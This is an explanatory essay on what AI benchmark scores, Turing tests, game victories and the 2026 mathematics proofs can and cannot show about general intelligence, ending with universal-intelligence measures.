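# What task performance can and cannot show about general intelligence

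## From a test score to a claim about general capability

People judge minds largely by how well they perform tasks. Schools set exams, biologists give crows puzzles, and AI companies test their systems with questions on law, mathematics and programming. Testers often treat a high score as a sign of general intelligence, an ability that would help the test-taker succeed at many other tasks. For AI systems, the usual term is *general capability*, the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for.

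Getting from a test score to a claim about general capability takes several inferences. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions on contract law correctly. A reader may conclude that the system would get about nine in ten such questions right, then that it is good at legal reasoning, and then, since legal reasoning is hard, that it can reason in general. Each conclusion is broader than the one before and needs support beyond the score. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M yields an inference I only together with assumptions A, and bolder inferences need more assumptions.

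### Three steps, and how each can fail

The hundred questions form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An old and simple one, MNIST, consists of small gray images of handwritten digits. The system names the digit, and its score is the share it gets right. (Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer tells good systems apart.)

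To get from the tested items to all items of the same kind, researchers treat the test as a sample. Let n be the number of items, xᵢ an item, yᵢ its right answer, and ℓ a measure of how far the system's answer f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. The average error on the test is then

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it serves as an estimate of R(f), the error the system would make on average over the whole population of such items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test items played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. A pupil who gets hold of the exam paper the night before breaks the condition of independence from the test, and the pupil's 95% is no guide to a fresh paper.

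Scores can contain smaller errors even when no one cheats. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was for years the main test of progress in image recognition. When one team built a new test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how it had collected the pictures, rather than to years of tuning models to the old test, because tuning should have made the drop larger for newer models and it was smaller. Scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how good either one is.

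The next step is to infer an ability from success at a kind of task. This assumes that the system succeeds by using that ability and not by some other route. A traveler who has memorized fifty phrasebook sentences can order dinner in any restaurant in Lisbon, including ones she has never entered, without being able to speak Portuguese. The best-documented failure of this inference is the case of Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums with his hoof and convinced an official German inquiry in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed in 1907 that he failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or he could not see the questioner's face.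 Hans was picking up small involuntary changes of expression and stopping at the right tap. His success carried over to new questions and new questioners, which is partly why so many experts believed in it, but he was not doing arithmetic. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

A pocket calculator shows how the last step, from an ability to general capability, can fail. It can do any sum that fits on its display, but it can do nothing else. Taking that step means assuming that abilities occur together. Testing more subjects helps less than one might expect. Reynolds (2026) explains why in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word that applies to things first examined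 before a certain future date if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but the first emerald found after that date would be green under one and blue under the other.

A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may do well only when the task is short, the format is familiar and the question contains everything needed to answer it. Both hypotheses predict the same results on these tests and on a fifth subject tested in the same format. A long task in an unfamiliar format would begin to distinguish them.

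Reynolds also points out that sound steps need not join up, and states the principle in symbols:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can each be well supported while the argument that chains them together is not, usually because the same term means something different in each. For example, a benchmark of "legal tasks" may test a bare model on questions that come with the relevant text, while a law firm gives its "legal tasks" to a product built on that model, with live search and a lawyer who checks the drafts. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented material, citing how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented material in responses to more than 17% of queries. The principle is a point of logic, and Reynolds does not estimate how often such arguments fail in practice.

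### Why the chain holds up better for people

Examiners routinely make all of these inferences about people, and they are usually right. Human test-takers share a biology and much of their schooling, so a correct answer to a long-division problem nearly always comes from doing long division. People's scores on different tests also correlate. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, tends to be better than average at number puzzles. Psychologists summarize this pattern in a single *general factor*. An employer who has seen one test result therefore knows a little about how the applicant would do on other tests.

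The inference from an exam score to general capability depends more on the background that candidates share than on the exam itself. A bar exam ranks people who can nearly all read a street sign and ask for help when an instruction makes no sense, so it doesn't test those abilities. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* contrasts people with software. A program trained to detect pedestrians can't be expected to read the signs beside them, whereas a human driver looking for pedestrians can't set aside everything else he knows about them.

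Researchers cannot assume either support when they test a machine. It may reach an answer in a way that has no human counterpart. Mitchell mentions models that have met the test questions in training, and models that piece an answer together from similar questions and answers. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that AI systems violate assumptions about behavior that evaluators inherited from testing people. Modern systems can react strongly to small, harmless changes in an input. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) cites a question-answering program that beat champion trivia players but placed Toronto in the United States, and programs that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add up seven ones. Those programs are long out of date, but few people who test humans would have thought to check for such gaps.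 Researchers also have to measure correlation afresh among AI systems rather than rely on the human result.

The behavior of another species is easy to misread even though it shares some of our biology, if none of our schooling. Mitchell gives the example of a monkey with what looks like a happy smile, which in monkeys signals terror.

### What a system did and what it can do

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence, terms they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Performance* is what a system does on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability the tester hopes to reveal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the example of students to show that either can occur without the other. One student performs well by cheating, without competence, while another knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

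Researchers can investigate whether a failure reflects a missing ability by removing an obstacle unrelated to that ability, as two of Firestone's cases show. Babies drop their toys as though they don't know that things fall, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at objects floating in midair than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that the babies knew about gravity and that poor control of their hands hid it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never speak English, but the shape of their vocal tract might have been the only cause. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became more reasonable to think that the ability was missing.

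A language model tested on whether it can follow a story character's false belief may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to argue that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a model has a capacity. It adds that human participants often get instructions and practice rounds that models don't, which is one of several obstacles to comparing them fairly.

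A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, not just what it did on one occasion. If Ana ran ten kilometers in 48 minutes on Sunday, that is a performance, while the claim that she can run that distance in under 50 minutes on a flat road in cool weather describes a capability, and the road and the weather are part of the claim. For an AI model, the conditions include the *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and which tools it can use. A model whose harness supplies a calculator and a notepad may pass an accounting test that it fails without them.

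### Evidence for an ability and a definition of it

Even a perfect test of an ability would not show what the ability is. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, a judge chats with one person and one machine and picks which is the person.

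Turing's own words fit badly with the view, held by many readers, that this defines thinking as passing the test. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could fail the game. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that he said in a 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give a definition of thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three interpretations of the switch. On the behaviorist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence view, whether a machine thinks depends on how people react to it in the game.

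The choice matters because of an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Block imagined a creature, since nicknamed Blockhead, that runs on a lookup table with a stored response to every possible input at every stage of its life. It would converse like anyone else, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he was right, and if such a creature is possible even in principle, then thinking cannot consist in passing the test. Passing can still be evidence of thinking, because no real machine could pass by using such a table. A table for just fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. However, there may be more practical ways to fake intelligence, and how much a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on the length of the game, the skill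 of the people in it and the number of games.

Language models can now pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analyzed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time when it was given no character to play. A behaviorist who treats the game as decisive would have to say that whether the model thinks depends on a paragraph in its instructions. Someone who treats the game as evidence can avoid that conclusion and ask what the judges based their choices on. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system that also had no character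 to play, won 21%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game may test humanlikeness rather than directly test intelligence, which is hard to dispute given ELIZA's result.

The conditions of the game matter too. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports an experiment with the older GPT-4 and no time limit, in which only one participant mistook the machine for the human. Temtsin suspects that machines passed earlier tests because the games were short. Short games cannot be the whole explanation, because when Jones and Bergen reran their study with fifteen-minute games, judges still chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time.

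A pass rate also needs to be compared with a *human baseline*, the score people get on the same test. In a simpler version of the game, the judge talks to a single hidden partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in only 66%. GPT-4 was therefore about 16 points below the human baseline, though it was about 50 points below a perfect score.

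### How well, how widely and how quickly

"More intelligent" can mean that a system does a given task better, that it does more tasks well, or that it learns new tasks faster. An average score mixes quality with breadth. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π over a set of tasks M as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where R(π, μ) is the system's score on task μ, E its expected value, and p(μ) the weight of that task. Take ten tasks of equal weight. One system scores 100 on five of them and 0 on the others, and a second system scores 50 on all ten. Both average 50. Their worst results, which Hernández-Orallo lists as another way to sum up a set of scores, are 0 and 50. The weights matter as well: whoever gives more weight to the specialist's five good tasks makes the specialist the better system.

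Neither figure measures speed of learning. Two clerks may use the same accounting software equally well in December, though one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed three months. Testing their work in December won't reveal this difference, which matters to an employer who is about to change software. Hernández-Orallo therefore wants specialized systems judged by what they do, and general ones by what they can learn to do. The builders of a specialized system may have done all the learning themselves. He remarks that when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was really the research team that won, with the help of a powerful computer.

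## What success at hard tasks and games shows

People often infer general intelligence from a single impressive feat. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. People need general intelligence to do task T.
2. System S does T.
3. So S has general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. A person needs to know the language well to check a letter for misspellings, but a program with a word list can do it without understanding the letter. For the argument to be valid, the first premise would have to be that *nothing* can do T without general intelligence. That covers every possible method, including ones nobody has invented yet, so a single machine that does T without general intelligence would refute it.

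### Chess and Go

For decades chess was the favorite candidate for such a task. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They thought so because a chess game can go in far too many ways for any machine to examine them all, so it seemed that a good program would have to pick out the promising moves, as people do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

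Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, worked by looking ahead. For each move it could make, it examined the possible replies, then its own answers to those, and so on down to some depth. At the end of each line of play, a formula e turned the position into a number, higher if the position was better for Deep Blue. The program then worked backward from those numbers to give every earlier position s a value V(s):

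- V(s) = e(s) if s is the end of a line,
- V(s) = the highest value among the next positions if Deep Blue is to move,
- V(s) = the lowest value among them if the opponent is to move.

Deep Blue scored chess positions with a formula that drew on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. IBM's engineers refined the formula with help from grandmasters. The machine played the move with the highest value, and a standard shortcut let it skip lines that could not affect the choice. With 480 purpose-built chips, it could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no machine could examine everything, but they overestimated how selective a machine would need to be.

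Headline writers in 1997 asked whether Deep Blue was truly intelligent. The answer was mostly no, according to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). Deep Blue could not even have played checkers, since its formula applied only to chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after an earlier version won a game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that a program can play chess without thinking deeply, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

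Researchers then turned to Go. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging a position. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built a program called AlphaGo that learned to judge positions instead. Its engineers first trained a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples, on about 30 million positions from games between strong players. The network learned to predict the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. The engineers then had versions of the network play each other and adjusted it toward moves that won. They used positions from such games to train a second network to estimate which side would win. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead as Deep Blue had, but far more selectively. One network suggested which moves to examine, and the other helped judge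 the resulting positions. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's way of choosing moves was closer to what the pioneers had in mind in 1958, but it didn't carry over to anything else. Its networks took in a 19-by-19 grid of stones. One gave a probability for each of the 361 points on the board, and the other gave the chance of winning. Neither could take a chess position as input, and training had tuned every internal number to Go. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one fairly general learning method, but the company trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

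Even within a game, a program can outplay every human and still lack the understanding a human champion would have. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and it won more than 97% of its games. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo failed to notice the danger until too late, a mistake no professional would make so often. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, won 14 of 15 games with the same trick in 2023.

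### When a critic changes the test

People who build AI systems have long complained that critics call a task proof of intelligence until a machine does it, and then say the task never needed intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now known as the *AI effect*, in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Reasoning this way makes it impossible for a machine to pass. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *New Math from OpenAI*, mocking people who three years earlier took comfort in language models' inability to do mathematics and who now need a new explanation of why the models' results don't count.

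Some of these reversals are reasonable, though. "Nothing can play great chess without general intelligence" was a claim about chess. Deep Blue showed that it was false, and Hofstadter acknowledged what he had learned about the task.

One way to tell a lesson from an evasion is to look at the critic's reason. A critic who points to Deep Blue's search and its formula is relying on how the machine works, which leads to the checkable prediction that it will be useless at other games. The objection that it's "just computation" would apply equally to any machine, whatever it did. It also helps to apply the new standard to people. If a proof doesn't count because it combines known techniques, then much published human mathematics doesn't count either. Another good sign is that the critic names the next test in advance and says what passing it would show, because an evader avoids the risk of being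 proved wrong.

Someone who thought that chess required general intelligence, then thought the same of Go, and was wrong both times should be less confident about the next task. This applies both to skeptics who treat an unsolved task as the true mark of intelligence and to enthusiasts who treat a machine's success at that task as a sign of general intelligence.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

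People pick tasks like chess as tests of intelligence because they find them hard. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this observation, now called *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Seeing, grasping and walking rest on hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so people do them without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and with effort. On this account, a task feels hard because our brains are badly equipped for it, so its difficulty for us is weak evidence of how much intelligence it needs.

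The paradox describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. Recognizing objects in photographs was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until neural networks became good at it in the 2010s. The examples are also somewhat selective, because people don't collect unsurprising cases, such as toddlers and computers both being able to tell red from green. Still, the paradox undermines the first premise of the hard-task argument, since the main reason to believe that premise was that the tasks are difficult for people.

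Researchers have tried to identify tasks that would require general ability, which they call *AI-complete*. The name is modeled on a term from computer science, where a problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to a certain large class and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Translation is a typical candidate. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to use the fact that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen to work out that "pen" here means a child's enclosure. Examples like this can depend on any fact about the world, so Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

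The comparison with NP-completeness is weaker than it sounds. Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert every other problem in the class into it. Nobody has a comparable proof that a good translator could be converted into a good nurse or a good chess player. By the mid-2010s, millions of people were using translation programs that had learned from pairs of sentences and could only translate. A defender can reply that those programs made mistakes on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. That is true, but the task said to require general intelligence is then flawless translation of any text.

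Success at a task is the strongest evidence of general ability when the task can contain other tasks. In an unrestricted conversation, one person can ask the other to add two numbers, explain a joke or plan a funeral, so doing well in *every* possible conversation would take something close to general ability. But a tester sees only a few conversations. The judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test mostly made small talk, although they could have asked about anything.

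### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics became the next major candidate for a task that would show general intelligence. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls this remark and forecasts made shortly before the proof, which expected it in 2035 or even 2050.

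On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which one unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open mathematics problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the problems range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and experts had failed for decades to solve many of them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing per result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a few exceptions, including the work on the Riemann zeta function. Mowshowitz adds that the typical solution took a single prompt, which could include an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open".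 OpenAI had turned to open problems because its models were scoring too high on its existing mathematics benchmarks for the benchmarks to be informative.

This is much stronger evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory was. Let G be the hypothesis that a system is generally capable, and E the evidence of what it has done. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

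so evidence favors G to the extent that it would be surprising if G were false. A chess victory turned out not to be very surprising without G, because engineers can build a chess machine. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a system without general ability has a 1-in-10 chance of having some special trick that cracks a given open problem. If each problem needs its own unrelated trick, the chance of cracking ten chosen problems is 1 in 10 billion. Nobody had fitted OpenAI's model to each of its 372 problems in the way that IBM's engineers had fitted Deep Blue to chess, so the explanation that served for Deep Blue is not available.

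The calculation depends heavily on the problems being unrelated. If a single narrow skill is enough for all ten, the chance goes back up to 1 in 10, however many problems there are. Patience combined with a vast knowledge of existing techniques could plausibly be such a skill. The mathematician Thomas Bloom described this skill when an earlier OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Bloom, who called the proof short and elementary and thought that someone could have found it in the 1980s. A human would probably have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and given up, while the model went on trying small variations. Sutherland told Scientific American that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation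 for being hard, so some famous problems may have easy solutions that nobody looked for.

Bloom expected that only a small proportion of open problems would be solved this way. The October release makes that harder to maintain as a full explanation, but OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed on. The failures might cluster in areas where existing techniques are not enough, or they might be scattered more or less at random, and these patterns would suggest quite different things about the model.

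Proving the Riemann hypothesis looked like a way to settle the matter. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies very precise estimates of how many primes there are below any given number. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859, and many believed a proof would take new theory. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

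Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that this case differed from the earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign. Until then, he said in a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Naming the problem in advance does address the worry that someone chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve. But people had also named chess, four decades before Deep Blue, and Deep Blue's win still did not show general intelligence. A famous, difficult task named in advance can still have a narrow solution.

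How Claude reached the proof matters more, and mathematicians are still working that out. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, drew on many ideas people had already considered, but that the new proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of it was new theory and how much was existing technique. Häggström reports the suggestion that the problem may have been easier than expected, and the reply from Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, that better methods for building AI may then also be easier to find than expected. Soares may be right to worry, but in this reply he accepts that the proof required less than people had thought, which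 is the point in dispute in the hard-task argument.

The two results are also evidence about different systems. Most of the October manuscripts came from a model working alone from a prompt, while the Riemann proof came from a model working with an expert number theorist. Alpöge says he steered the work toward combining two ideas that he had seen together in a simpler setting, after which Claude began to leave him in awe and far outpaced him near the end. The proof shows what they could do together, but another experiment would be needed to show what Claude could have done with a less able partner.

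A feat doesn't show when an ability appeared. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, and many people took this as a sign that the new model was a leap forward. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* pointed out that this conclusion needs a control showing that older models couldn't do it. A mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, so perhaps nobody had prompted it properly before.

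Some critics have responded by changing what counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede want a proof to be something that people can share and understand, and Claude's is certainly not that yet. Its explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it. The concern predates AI proofs like Claude's, so this is not a textbook case of the AI effect. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised it in 1979 about the four-color theorem, which mathematicians had proved by using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. It is a serious view about what mathematicians want from their subject, but it doesn't justify discounting the achievement, because the challenge people had set was to establish whether the hypothesis is true.

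Unlike most human tasks, all of these problems are stated exactly, have answers that are either right or wrong, and rely on background that is in print. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because their answers can be checked. Only five years earlier, an OpenAI system had scored 55% on a test of elementary word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Häggström names software engineering and cybersecurity as the other fields with tremendous advances over the past year, and results there can often be checked too, by whether a program runs or a break-in works. In May, Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published an email in which the computer scientist Cal Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight, because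 its most impressive results came from a few areas. The autumn's results made Newport's doubts about the mathematics itself look badly dated, but they did not answer his objection about the narrow range of successes, because they were also in mathematics.

Mathematicians come up with conjectures as well as solve given problems. Mowshowitz noted in October that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at coming up with them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Such a model's abilities would be very jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The 2026 results justify great confidence that these models can solve hard, exactly stated problems across mathematics. They do not test whether a model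 can decide what is worth doing, work with people who want different things, or learn unfamiliar rules by trial and error.

### Testing with many games

Since a single game can have a narrow solution, an obvious remedy is to test the same system on many games. This tests breadth only if one system has to play every game without separate training for each. AlphaZero's results on several games don't meet this condition, because each game had its own trained network.

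In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on the whole range of games that people could design and enjoy. They argue that people invent games as small-scale versions of real activities, so together the games require nearly every skill people need. As a first step, they took 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, added popular independent games from the online store Steam, and kept 100 that were well liked, quick to play and easy to score. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and people played these versions and asked for fixes until they worked, which took about half an hour per game. The team keeps 90 of the games private so that they don't end up in training data, and can produce more.

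The human comparison came from 106 people recruited online, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece, giving about eleven players per game. The seven AI models, all from 2025, could not play in real time, so the test software paused the game every second. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots, a description of the game and its own notes, then chose its key presses for the next second. Many models took at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play.

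Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100 and combined a model's scores with a geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. GPT-5.2 came first with 8.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 7.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 7.5. The models' results varied widely between games. They made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, reached 10 to 30% of the human score on most of the rest, and beat the median person on a handful of easy ones. The scoring rule counts anything below 1 as 1, so a model that scored 25 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35 would get a geometric mean of about 8, while its ordinary average would be about 16.

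The models failed in ways that a chess match or a mathematics test would not reveal. In a puzzle about sorting colored liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept attempting pours that the rules forbid, while people make this mistake a few times and then stop. In a game based on Angry Birds, it often fired in the wrong direction, or horizontally, as though there were no gravity. The models did about as badly on games that need little timing, so slow reactions are not the main cause. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or *world-model learning*, which means working out unstated rules by playing. This ranking is tentative because only four of the 100 games mainly test planning, and none mainly test memory.

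Ying and colleagues tested whether the suite measures anything beyond skill at small video games by checking whether models that did well on it also did well elsewhere. The seven models' overall ranking agreed closely with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. For particular abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.90, between physical reasoning in the games and a test of everyday physical knowledge, down to 0.66, between world-model learning and the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

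Seven models are very few for this purpose, and Ying and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two rankings of seven models agree perfectly, and then the models in first and fourth place change places in one of them. Each now has d = 3, so Σd² = 18 and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.68. In the games, GPT-5.2 was first with 8.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fourth with 7.1, and the differences among the top six models were within the range of chance. With only seven models, correlations as low as 0.66 or 0.70 also fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the same models come out ahead on both tests. It could arise because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, and it is compatible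 with all of them playing badly.

The low scores come from models about a year older than those that produced the autumn's mathematics, so the two sets of results don't describe a single system. The scores may also have depended on the harness. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9, while the slightly newer Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 inside Claude Code, a more elaborate harness. Because both the model and the harness changed, the comparison can't show which made the difference.

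Success on such a suite would be harder to attribute to specific preparation than Deep Blue's success at chess, since a system's makers could not have prepared it for each private game. They could still have prepared it for this type of game. All 100 are two-minute keyboard games, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar ones, much as companies have trained models on mathematics. Ying and colleagues want to add longer games with richer stories and more social reasoning, which would make such training less useful. But a forty-hour game would be much more expensive to test, and few volunteers would finish it to provide the human scores.

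## Reward as a measure of general intelligence

Anyone building a suite of 100 games has to choose which games to include and how much each should count. One ambitious proposal is to include every possible task and score a system by the reward it earns across all of them. *Reward* is a number that a system receives as it acts and tries to maximize, like points in a game. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of AI that builds systems that learn by trial and error to earn more reward.

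Some people claim that the reward a system earns *measures* its intelligence, which is easy to confuse with the claim that pursuing reward *produces* intelligence. Either could be true without the other. For example, grades may measure a pupil's French quite well even if chasing grades is a poor way to learn the language. Hunger may have helped to make animals intelligent, even though the amount an animal eats doesn't measure its intelligence.

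### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on, from a coin game to a whole world. They represent goals by reward because a tester can't explain a goal to a dog or a simple program, but can reward it for getting closer. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

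Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

where

- π is the agent, which amounts to a rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far,
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness,
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1,
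- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ,
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.

This is Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance with a particular choice of weights. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that agent's win rate falls to 18%, while an agent that keeps track of the results and switches to guessing two heads wins 81% of the time. Agents that learn therefore win more across the whole range of coin biases.

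Deep Blue would score very low on this measure, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This ranking seems right for a measure of generality.

A drawback of these weights is that any single complex environment barely affects the score. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, for example, chess would contribute at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to any agent's score. Learning to play it perfectly, or mastering any other single task of that complexity, would make no visible difference. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a very high score has to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But the ranking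 of two middling agents will depend almost entirely on how they do in very simple environments.

### Why some environments have to count for more

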